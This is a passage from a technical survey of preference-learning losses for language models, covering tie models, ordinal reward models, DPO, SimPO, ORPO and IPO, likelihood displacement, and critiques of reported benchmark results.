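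Soft labels can also keep scores too close together. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that soft labels did not help a reward model separate similar responses in ambiguous data, whereas a margin helped slightly. The researchers therefore added an adaptive margin to the loss for all their data. Their result fits the gradients, since a label near 0.5 pulls two scores together and a margin pushes them apart.

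### Models with a tie

The Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to ties. A common workaround is to count a tie as half a win for each side, which is equivalent to a soft label of 0.5. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes this workaround for chatbot rankings. Two older models instead give ties their own probability.

Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967 that a judge reports a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold η (eta):

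P(y₁ wins) = sigmoid(s − η), P(y₂ wins) = sigmoid(−s − η)

The remaining probability is the probability of a tie. At η = 0, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. For a win, the loss is the margin loss with m = η.

In Davidson's model of 1970, a win for y₁, a win for y₂ and a tie have probabilities in the ratio

e^(s/2) : e^(−s/2) : ν

where ν (nu) sets how common ties are. Its value depends on the application, as *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) notes. The odds of a win against a loss are eˢ, so the Bradley-Terry model still holds exactly among the votes that are not ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* explains that Davidson wanted to preserve this property, which follows from an axiom of choice by Duncan Luce and which the Rao-Kupper model lacks.

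To compare them, suppose that judges call two equally good answers a tie 20% of the time, which requires η = 0.405 and ν = 0.5:

| Model | Win, tie and loss at s = 0.847 | Wins among decisive votes | Tie at s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 0.61, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Davidson | 0.57, 0.19, 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The models also differ in how much a recorded tie counts. In the Rao-Kupper model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the product of the two win probabilities, so the loss on a tie equals the loss on one full win for each side, plus a constant. In Davidson's model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the square root of that product, so a tie counts as half a win for each side. When s is large, a tie therefore pulls s back about twice as strongly in the Rao-Kupper model.

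Neither model has a clear record of improving results. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) found that Davidson's model fitted its data significantly worse than simple rules for counting ties, which surprised the researchers. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from a tie model in preference learning, but leaves for future work any tests on datasets in which people marked the ties.

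### Ordinal regression with learned thresholds

The Rao-Kupper model, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out, is an ordered logit with one threshold on each side of zero. Afsharrad and colleagues use several thresholds on each side, one for every grade. The likelihood follows from a simple account of how an annotator picks a grade:

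1. The annotator perceives the score difference with a random error, s + ε. The error has a logistic distribution, so the probability that ε is below t is sigmoid(t).
2. Six thresholds, ζ₋₃ < ζ₋₂ < ζ₋₁ < ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃ (zeta), divide the number line into seven bands. The annotator reports the grade of the band that contains the perceived difference, from −3 to 3.
3. The perceived difference is below a threshold ζ if ε is below ζ − s, which has probability sigmoid(ζ − s).
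4. The probability of a grade whose band runs from a to b is therefore sigmoid(b − s) − sigmoid(a − s), and the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability.

The gradient simplifies to 1 − sigmoid(a − s) − sigmoid(b − s). It is zero at the midpoint of the band, so every grade with two finite boundaries has a finite target. The following example uses thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3:

| Grade | Band | Probability at s = 0.847 | Gradient at s = 0 | Target for s |
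|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ much better | above 3 | 0.10 | −0.95 | infinite |
| y₁ better | 1.5 to 3 | 0.24 | −0.77 | 2.25 |
| y₁ slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.24 | −0.44 | 1 |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.12 | 0.44 | −1 |
| y₂ better | −3 to −1.5 | 0.07 | 0.77 | −2.25 |
| y₂ much better | below −3 | 0.02 | 0.95 | minus infinity |

If an annotator marks the first answer "better" when s = 0.847, the loss is −log 0.238, or 1.43, and the gradient of −0.55 pushes s towards 2.25.

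The top band has no upper boundary, so its loss is −log sigmoid(s − 3), the same as with a margin of 3. More generally, when the margin equals a grade's lower threshold, the loss is the negative log of the probability that the annotator chose *at least* that grade. Afsharrad and colleagues object that margins have no underlying model of how people assign grades. This reading supplies part of such a model, because it treats the margin loss as an ordered logit that ignores each band's upper boundary.

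The researchers tested a symmetric version, with ζ₋ₖ = −ζₖ, and an asymmetric version with six free thresholds. They justify the asymmetric version by citing biases such as a greater reluctance to endorse than to criticise. But strongly endorsing one response also means strongly criticising the other, and the order of the responses is usually arbitrary, so asymmetric thresholds can capture little besides position bias.

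They also tested an "all-threshold" loss, which adds up six binary losses, one for whether s lies above each threshold. As printed, the formula gives a slight preference for the first output the same loss as a tie, but gives a slight preference for the second its own range of s. If the code follows the formula, the results below may understate how well this loss can perform.

### Why the thresholds need a penalty

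Learning the thresholds together with the scores brings back the problem of infinite targets. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair already lies in the correct band, multiplying all scores and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss, which approaches zero as the multiplier grows.

For example, if a pair is graded "slightly better", the band for that grade runs from 0.5 to 1.5, and s = 1, then the grade has a probability of 0.24 and the loss is 1.41. Doubling s and both limits of the band reduces the loss to 0.77, and multiplying the original values by ten reduces it to 0.01. The bands widen while the annotator's random error stays the same size, so the model in effect implies that annotators almost never misjudge a pair. If similar pairs have different grades and the network cannot memorise them, some pairs fall outside the bands for their grades, which limits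 the growth in scale.

The remedy is to add the penalty λ(ζ₋₃² + … + ζ₃²) to the loss. Without it, the outer thresholds grew throughout training. They settled when λ was 0.1 or 1, although at 0.1 they moved in sudden jumps, and the researchers excluded checkpoints saved during those jumps. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) similarly adds a penalty to the likelihoods of the older Rao-Kupper and Davidson models for datasets in which the usual estimates do not exist.

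The penalty only partly solves the problem. Afsharrad and colleagues state that it ensures a finite optimum, but with the thresholds held in place, the loss for a "much better" pair still falls as s grows. Shared network weights and early stopping have to limit those scores, as they do with binary labels. The penalty also pulls the thresholds towards zero even when they are not too large, so λ partly determines the scale of the scores.

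### Results across three base models

Afsharrad and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B. They trained each model on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 for eight passes, picked the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, and tested it on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which focuses on subtle differences and on style. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the best result in each row in bold:

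| Benchmark, data and model | Margin | Weight | Soft label | Ordered logit, symmetric | Ordered logit, asymmetric | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2, Llama | 65.7 | 62.1 | 58.8 | 65.1 | 61.6 | **65.8** |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2, Mistral | 60.7 | 63.0 | 53.5 | **64.7** | 58.0 | 60.1 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 62.5 | 60.5 | 62.7 | **63.7** | 57.3 | 61.4 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3, Llama | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.1 | **67.6** | 66.6 | 64.8 |
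| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3, Mistral | **62.0** | 58.4 | 58.3 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 56.5 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 60.9 | 60.7 | 58.7 | **61.5** | 56.3 | 55.3 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | **84.3** | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
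| RewardBench, HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | **80.7** | 76.5 | 76.4 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 | 74.9 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | **76.4** | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| Mean of the twelve rows | 69.1 | 69.4 | 66.8 | **71.1** | 67.6 | 68.0 |

The symmetric ordered logit has the best average in seven of the twelve combinations, though two of those wins are by 0.3 points or less. Overall, it beats the weighted loss by 1.7 points. The other two ordinal methods do no better on average than margins or weights, so learning the thresholds alone does not improve accuracy.

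Much of the variation in the table is probably due to chance, since each entry appears to be a single run. The asymmetric ordered logit adds only three parameters to the symmetric one, too few to cause noticeable overfitting in a model with billions, yet it scores 3.5 points lower on average. Zephyr 7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, but the two differ by more than 11 points on RewardBench when trained with soft labels on HelpSteer2. A lead of one or two points could easily change with another random seed.

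The comparison also has no row for plain binary labels, so it cannot show how much the grades contribute. Eight passes is a lot for this kind of model. Wang and colleagues used one pass for their Bradley-Terry models because further passes sharply raised the validation loss. Choosing the checkpoint by validation accuracy partly offsets the effect of the extra passes.

### Smaller errors or smaller scores

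Afsharrad and colleagues compared the errors of the symmetric ordered logit with those of a binary Bradley-Terry model, using Llama trained on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the binary model ranked 433 pairs wrongly and the ordered logit 282. In those pairs, the worse response outscored the better one by an average of 3.83 under the binary model and 0.50 under the ordered logit. The largest margins were around 20 and 2.5, respectively. The researchers conclude that the ordered logit is much better calibrated.

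The error margin cannot establish this, because it depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score of the binary model by 7.6 would reduce its mean error margin to 0.50 without changing any ranking. The two scales are almost certainly different. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordinal scores small. In the regularised runs on HelpSteer3, preferred responses typically scored between 0 and 2 on evaluation data and rejected ones between −2 and −1. A binary loss does not limit the scores in this way, and the best Bradley-Terry model of Wang and colleagues produced scores from −33.5 to 2.65.

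The difference would still matter to someone who reads sigmoid(s) as a probability. A gap of 3.83 in the wrong direction means 98% confidence in the worse response, and a gap of 0.50 means 62%. But a model that gave every pair a gap of 0.01 would look even better by this measure. It would be badly underconfident on easy pairs, so a fair test would also include the pairs that the model ranks correctly. For reinforcement learning, a smaller scale is no advantage in itself, since dividing all scores by 7.6 has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying β by 7.6.

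The drop from 433 errors to 282 does not depend on scale and is the stronger result, but it is hard to reconcile with the main table. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so 282 errors mean an accuracy of 90.6%, while the table gives 84.3% for the same method, model and training data. The benchmark's average gives equal weight to four categories of different sizes, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

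### Predicting the grade

Unlike a binary model, an ordinal model can also predict which grade an annotator will give. Afsharrad and colleagues report that their Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 predicted the exact grade for about 55% of validation pairs and came within one level for 85%. On the HelpSteer2 test set of 448 pairs, the corresponding figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. HelpSteer3 has several times as many training pairs, which may explain part of the difference.

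On HelpSteer2, the researchers also asked whether learning the thresholds during training is necessary. They took finished reward models trained with a margin, a weight or soft labels, froze their scores, and fitted thresholds afterwards. The last row of the table is an estimate, based on the distribution of grades that Wang and colleagues report for the dataset, of the result of predicting a tie every time:

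| Method | Mean error in levels | Exact | Within one level | Within two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, learned jointly | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% |
| Margin, thresholds fitted later | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Weight, thresholds fitted later | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |
| Soft label, thresholds fitted later | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| Always a tie | about 1.4 | about 22% | about 55% | about 83% |

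The jointly trained model clearly beats the constant guess, but all three alternatives do worse than the constant guess, which suggests a flaw in how the researchers fitted the thresholds. They used the same pairs the reward models had trained on for five passes. A model usually separates familiar pairs more widely than new ones, so the thresholds would be in the wrong places for the test set. The soft-label model reached only 14.7% exact accuracy even on the training pairs, so its thresholds may not have converged. Fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs would be a fairer test of whether joint training is necessary.

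A correctly predicted tie also needs careful interpretation. The zeros in HelpSteer2-Preference are averages of grades that disagreed, but the ordered logit treats them as pairs a single annotator perceived as nearly equal.

### Label noise

In a final experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted some of the HelpSteer2 grades before training the symmetric ordered logit on Llama. They either shifted a grade by one level, up or down at random, or replaced it with a random grade:

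| Grades altered | Shifted, RewardBench | Shifted, RM-Bench | Random, RewardBench | Random, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 65.4 | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 67.3 | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 66.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 65.5 | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 64.7 | 53.2 | 45.2 |

Even shifting every grade by one level made little difference. The researchers call this noise systematic and say the learned thresholds absorb it, but the shifts go up or down at random, so there is no consistent bias to absorb. A simpler explanation is that a one-level shift never reverses a preference. "Slightly better" can become a tie or "better", but not "slightly worse", so the noise preserves most of the information that the benchmarks test.

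A random grade reverses a clear preference three times in seven, so replacing 25% of the grades reverses about 11% of clear preferences. The researchers describe performance at this level as matching the clean baseline, which is true on RM-Bench but not on RewardBench, where accuracy fell by 3.9 points. That drop is hard to interpret because the model trained on 100% shifted grades scored 3.8 points higher than the one trained on 75%, and more noise is very unlikely to have caused the improvement.

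## Scores computed from a sequence model's own likelihoods

DPO and related methods score outputs by the language model's own likelihoods. These sum to 1 over all possible outputs for a prompt, so one can rise only if others fall, whereas a reward model can in principle raise one output's score without changing the others. Likelihoods also shrink with each added token, so the choice of scale determines how length affects the score.

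### Why raw probabilities fail

The simplest score difference would be s = π(y₁ | x) − π(y₂ | x). It lies between −1 and 1, which confines the predicted preference probability p to between 0.27 and 0.73. To match the seven-to-three vote, s has to reach 0.847, so the model would have to give the first answer a likelihood of at least 0.847. That is possible for a one-word answer but not for a paragraph that could be worded in many ways. An output of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a likelihood of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. For any pair of such outputs, s is practically zero and p is practically 0.5.

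Training could not correct this, because the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm:

∇π = π × ∇log π

For the 100-token output, the gradient is about 10³⁰ times smaller than that of the log-likelihood. Squared error on preference probabilities saturates in the same way, but far less severely. Multiplying the scores by a large constant would not help, because a constant that suits 100-token outputs is wrong by a factor of about 10³⁰ for 200-token outputs.

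The log-likelihood avoids the problem because its gradient is a sum over tokens, but its value still depends on length. At a probability of 0.5 per token, an output of 120 tokens has a log-likelihood 13.9 nats lower than one of 100 tokens. With β = 0.1, this difference in length alone gives s = 1.39 and a preference probability of 0.80 for the shorter output.

### Three scales for sequence scores

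DPO, SimPO and ORPO deal with length in different ways. Writing |y| for the number of tokens in y, they score an output as follows:

- DPO: β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))
- SimPO: (β / |y|) log π(y | x)
- ORPO: log(P / (1 − P)), where P = π(y | x)^(1/|y|)

DPO's score starts at zero for every output, so it doesn't initially favor short ones. But it is still a sum over tokens, so raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 1 nat to the score of a 100-token output and 4 nats to that of a 400-token output. The score also measures only the change from the reference model. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that the winner had a lower average log-likelihood than the loser in almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by implicit reward. They see this as a mismatch between training and text generation, which depends on the likelihoods themselves.

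SimPO therefore drops the reference model and averages the log-likelihood over tokens, so each token in a 400-token output has a quarter of the weight of one in a 100-token output. For a recorded win, the loss is −log sigmoid(s − γ), where γ is a fixed margin like those used in reward models. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5.

The SimPO paper also reports results for a version that sums the log-likelihood without dividing by length. When the winner is longer, its sum starts well below the loser's, and training has to inflate the probabilities of long outputs to close the gap. The resulting model wrote long, repetitive text, and the length-controlled win rate of Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. Part of that drop may come from scale if the researchers did not lower β to match, since the score of a 200-token response is 200 times larger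 when summed than when averaged. The rank correlation between response length and average log-likelihood was 0.82 for this version, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) designed ORPO to replace separate instruction tuning. It scores an output by the log-odds of P, the geometric mean of the output's token probabilities. Its loss is the ordinary loss for imitating the winner plus λ times −log sigmoid(s), where s is the winner's log-odds minus the loser's. Hong and colleagues interpret the odds as how much more likely the model is to generate the output than not. That interpretation does not hold when the likelihood is length-normalised. At P = 0.5 the odds are even, but a 100-token output has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

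When P is small, the log-odds nearly equal log P, and ORPO's score is close to SimPO's with β = 1. A 1% relative increase in P adds more to ORPO's score as P rises, about 0.02 at P = 0.5 and 0.1 at P = 0.9. Hong and colleagues argue that odds ratios discriminate more mildly than probability ratios. They drew pairs of random probabilities and found that log odds ratios spread more widely than log probability ratios multiplied by a β of 0.2 or 1, so the loss can fall without an extreme contrast between the outputs. Much of this difference in spread comes from scale, because a β of about 1.8 would give both the same standard deviation.

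Meng and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2, using the win rate that corrects for length. They included R-DPO, which adds an explicit length term to DPO:

| Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% | 17.4% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8% | 27.3% | 24.5% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2% | 17.6% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
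| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3% | 41.1% | 28.5% | 44.7% |

SimPO leads in every row, but its developers ran the comparison. The methods scored almost the same on MT-Bench. All the labels were binary, so the results do not show which scale suits graded labels.

### What a graded label demands

The target for s is logit(q) on all three scales. For DPO, this means a log-ratio margin of

h = logit(q) / β

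For the seven-to-three vote, h must reach 8.47 nats at β = 0.1 but only 0.847 nats at β = 1. The table adds the gap in average log-likelihood that SimPO would need with β = 2 and no extra margin:

| Label q | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 | SimPO, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.05 nats | 0.41 nats | 0.20 nats per token |
| 0.7 | 8.47 nats | 0.85 nats | 0.42 nats per token |
| 0.9 | 21.97 nats | 2.20 nats | 1.10 nats per token |
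| 0.99 | 45.95 nats | 4.60 nats | 2.30 nats per token |

β therefore matters as much as the label. A label of 0.7 at β = 0.1 demands the same margin as a label of 0.9998 at β = 1. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that existing methods typically use one β for all pairs, which treats every annotation as equally decisive. Graded labels relax this assumption, but their effect on the likelihoods still depends on β.

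The margin of 8.47 nats, a factor of about 4,800 in the likelihood ratio, can still be a small change per token. If both answers have 200 tokens and each accounts for half the change, each token's log-probability moves by only 0.02 on average. The change per token is much larger with one-token answers. If the winner starts at a probability of 0.5, it can gain at most 0.69 nats, so the loser has to become at least 2,400 times less likely.

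A small β also slows training. At β = 0.1 the target is ten times as far away as at β = 1, and the initial gradient is ten times smaller, because the gradient of the loss in h is β(p − q). Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, largely correct for the smaller gradient but not for the greater distance, so a model trained with a small β may stop well short of the target.

SimPO's target is a difference between the current likelihoods, not a change from a starting point, so some pairs may meet it before training begins, while others are very far from it. At q = 0.7 and β = 2, the winner's P must be 1.53 times the loser's. If the loser's P is 0.7, the winner's would have to be 1.07, which is impossible, so the loser's P has to fall. ORPO uses log-odds, which have no upper limit, so with the loser's P still at 0.7, the winner would need a P of 0.84.

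### One condition for two likelihoods

As with reward distillation, all these targets fix only a difference. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a soft label of 10/11 and β = 1. The reference model gives the winner a likelihood of 0.02 and the loser 0.01, so the loss is lowest when the winner is 20 times as likely as the loser. Likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.02 meet this condition and make both answers more likely than before, but 0.002 and 0.0001 also meet it and make both less likely. At this ratio, the two likelihoods can rise only until they sum to 1, but they can keep falling towards zero.

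In practice they often do fall. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses drops even though the loss improves. They produced it in a very simple setting: they fine-tuned a model to agree or disagree with statements in one word, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one preferred and one dispreferred token. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts:

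| Model | Preferred and dispreferred token | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, and "Yes" after a space |

The shift was harmless for Llama because the tokens that gained probability mean the same as the preferred one. For the other two models, training to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

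Razin and colleagues trace this to how a language model scores tokens. The model compares the hidden embedding, a vector that represents the text so far, with a vector for each possible next token. Training moves the hidden embedding towards the winner's vector and away from the loser's. Whatever the two vectors share cancels out, so when the tokens are similar, the remaining direction may have little to do with the winner. "No" and "Never" share their negative meaning, which may be why "Yes" can become more likely.

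For longer outputs, the CHES score measures how similar the winner and loser in a pair are. It adds up the hidden embeddings along each output, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared norm of the winner's sum. In experiments with three models trained on subsets of 512 pairs chosen by this score, higher-scoring subsets lowered the winners' log-likelihood more, while low-scoring subsets raised it. Pairs with a longer loser tend to score higher because the hidden embeddings of different outputs mostly have positive inner products.

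Displacement made models less safe when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train them to refuse unsafe requests. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B IT. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model had chosen the preferred one. Razin and colleagues add that displacement is probably often benign in general training, since DPO has improved many models.

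Later work has also found that the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses can fall. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both dropped sharply on test data, so the effect is not confined to the training pairs. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both falling in Pythia 410M, a much smaller model, even as the separation between them improved. *ACPO* (2026) addresses this displacement in models that process images as well as text. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities collapse. A fall in a response's total log-likelihood therefore need not mean that tokens throughout the response have become less likely.

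### Does a finite target limit the fall?

A finite target limits the fall only indirectly. For a soft label, the gradient of the DPO loss in the model's weights is

β(p − q) × (∇log π(y₁ | x) − ∇log π(y₂ | x))

The label appears only in the first factor, which sets the size and sign of the step. If a model trains on one pair in small, plain gradient steps, it follows the same path with a label of 0.7 as with a recorded win, but stops once h reaches the target. Up to that point, any fall in the winner's likelihood is the same for both labels. The soft label therefore works like early stopping, and the stopping point depends on β. The model stops after 0.847 nats at β = 1 and after 8.47 nats at β = 0.1. With many pairs, this limit on the fall is unreliable, because training on other pairs can lower both likelihoods further without changing their ratio.

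Razin and colleagues repeated their one-token tests with the identity objective of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, which has a finite target for h, and found similar displacement. Graded labels might still help indirectly, because two near-identical refusals would probably have a label close to 0.5, which would make the push on such pairs weak. But outputs can have similar hidden embeddings and still differ clearly in quality.

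Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, explain theoretically why the KL penalty does not prevent the fall in likelihood. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, which penalises departures from the reference model only on outputs in the dataset. Under that objective, the best policy gives every output in the dataset at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference likelihood if some output outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. This condition is easy to meet when the dataset has two outputs per prompt. The result holds even with finite rewards, so finite targets do not rule out these solutions.

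### Holding up the winner's likelihood

Preventing the fall requires a second condition, so Asadi and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the sum of the two log-likelihoods near its reference value. With this constraint, there is a single solution for the seven-to-three vote at β = 0.1, in which the winner's log-likelihood rises by 4.24 nats and the loser's falls by the same amount. They report better MT-Bench results than with plain DPO.

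ORPO's imitation term acts more directly to keep the preferred response likely. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the small model OPT 350M on preferred responses alone, the log-probabilities of the rejected responses also rose. With ORPO, the log-probabilities of the preferred responses were about the same as in that run, while those of the rejected responses fell. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding an imitation term to DPO also prevented the drop in refusals. Discarding all but the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rate further.

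In SquaredPO, Pipano and colleagues replace the score β log t with β(log t)/t, where t is the ratio of an output's current likelihood to its reference likelihood. The effective β therefore grows as an output becomes less likely. If the winner stays at its reference likelihood, fitting the seven-to-three vote at β = 0.1 requires the loser to fall to about 19% of its reference likelihood, compared with 1/4,800 under DPO. SquaredPO discourages both likelihoods from falling together, but they still can, because the label sets only one condition on the two. In tests on Llama 3 8B Instruct, Pipano and colleagues report less displacement than with DPO and competitive performance.

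## Which policy a preference probability implies: logit and identity objectives

In DPO, a label q sets a target of logit(q)/β for the log-ratio margin h. This target follows from what DPO maximises, so a different objective gives a different target for the same label. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues made the choice of objective explicit by defining a family of objectives directly in terms of preference probabilities.

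### A general objective

For a given prompt, let P(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a random judge prefers y to y′, and let μ (mu) be the distribution that supplies the outputs for comparison. The policy π should maximise the average of

Ψ(P(y ≻ y′))

over outputs y from π and y′ from μ, minus τ times the KL divergence between π and π_ref. The function Ψ (psi) never decreases, and it sets how much a given chance of winning is worth. The constant τ (tau) is the price of leaving the reference model, like β in DPO.

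The solution has the same form as in the derivation of DPO. Let g(y) be the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) over opponents y′ from μ. The best policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(g(y)/τ), so the margin between two outputs is

h = (g(y₁) − g(y₂)) / τ

Suppose Ψ is the logit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, logit P(y ≻ y′) equals r(y) − r(y′), so g(y) is the reward r(y) minus the opponents' average reward. That average is the same for every y and drops out of h. The optimum is therefore the policy that DPO and reinforcement learning on the true reward are both meant to find.

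The simplest alternative is the identity, Ψ(q) = q, which makes g(y) the average win rate of y against outputs from μ. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call the resulting method identity preference optimisation, or IPO.

### From win rates to a squared loss

A dataset contains votes on pairs, not average win rates. IPO's loss gets around this in three steps:

1. Ask every pair to satisfy h = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))/τ, and penalise the squared error. If μ and π_ref cover the same outputs, only the optimal policy has zero loss.

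2. Replace the unknown difference in win rates with the recorded vote, 1 if y₁ won and 0 if it lost. For a single pair this is wrong even on average, because the vote estimates P(y₁ ≻ y₂) and not a difference between two win rates. But h is a difference between one term for each output, and both outputs come from μ. Over all pairs, the errors therefore change the loss only by a constant.

3. Enter each comparison in both orders. With the winner first, the target for h is 1/τ, and with the loser first it is 0. The sum (h − 1/τ)² + h² is lowest halfway between the two, so the loss for a recorded win is (h − 1/(2τ))², up to constants.

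*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* gives a version for soft labels:

(h − (2q − 1)/(2τ))²

The identity objective, like the squared error on logits, is quadratic in h, but its target is linear in the label. Ten separate votes, seven for and three against, therefore lead to the same fit as one label of 0.7, because seven targets of 1/(2τ) and three of −1/(2τ) average to 0.2/τ. For the same reason, noisy labels that are right on average cause no bias. A label of 1 needs no clipping because its target is finite.

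The loss also equals (½ + τh − q)²/τ², which is the squared error of predicting q as ½ + τh, divided by τ². A model trained with IPO therefore implies a preference probability of ½ + τh. At h = 0.2/τ this probability is 0.7, whereas sigmoid(τh) would give 0.55.

### Two outputs

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible outputs, and that π_ref and μ both give each a probability of one half. An output's opponent is then the other output half the time and a copy of itself half the time, which counts as an even contest. The first output has a win rate of ¼ + q/2 and the second ¼ + (1 − q)/2, so they differ by (2q − 1)/2. With the logit, the two values are ½ logit(q) and −½ logit(q), which differ by logit(q). The optimal margins are therefore

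- logit(q)/τ for the logit
- (2q − 1)/(2τ) for the identity

Since the reference model is indifferent, the trained model's odds for the first output are eʰ to 1:

| Label q | Logit, τ = 1 | Identity, τ = 1 | Identity, τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.11 | 1.49 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.22 | 2.23 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.49 | 4.95 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1.63 | 7.10 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 1.65 | 7.36 |
| 1 | infinite | 1.65 | 7.39 |

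At τ = 1, a label of 0.99 leads to odds of 99 to 1 under the logit and about 1.6 to 1 under the identity. Part of this gap is a difference in scale, because the logit is four times as steep as the identity at q = 0.5. Dividing the identity's τ by four removes that part (last column). The two objectives then give nearly the same odds for close calls, including the seven-to-three vote, and diverge only as the preference becomes clear.

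### Why near-certain preferences defeat the KL penalty

Putting all probability on an output y incurs a finite KL penalty of τ × (−log π_ref(y)), which is 0.69τ in the two-output example. Under the logit, the gain from doing so is ½ logit(q), which grows without limit as q approaches 1. However large τ is, the gain is therefore many times the penalty when q is close enough to 1. Under the identity, the gain is at most 0.25, so τ still affects the policy even when every judge agrees.

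Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the difference with three outputs and one vote on each pair: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. They trained a small table of probabilities for 18,000 steps, ten times for each setting. DPO converged to always choosing a, whatever the value of τ. The IPO optimum for these votes has margins of 1/(3τ) between adjacent outputs, which gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at τ = 1.

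They point out that the opposite case is more common in real data. An output that never wins a comparison gets probability zero from DPO, and a large output space with few votes contains many such outputs. (The experiment they offer for this is hard to follow. Its dataset, as printed, has votes only between a and b, and then neither loss depends on the third output at all.)

Soft labels reduce this problem as long as they stay away from 0 and 1. At τ = 0.1, raising a label from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the target likelihood ratio by a factor of about 10 billion under the logit objective and by 9% under the identity objective. With the logit, labels from an AI judge therefore offer little protection if most of them are above 0.95, and labels from a unanimous panel offer none because they are exactly 0 or 1.

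An underfitted reward model has a similar effect to a soft label. If training stops when a unanimous pair has a score difference of 3, the second stage treats the pair as though 95% of judges agreed.

According to *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), DPO needs a large penalty coefficient β to avoid overfitting to the reward, but a large β causes high bias. The paper proposes a method based on the chi-squared divergence that avoids overfitting with a comparatively small β.

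### What the bounded margin leaves undone

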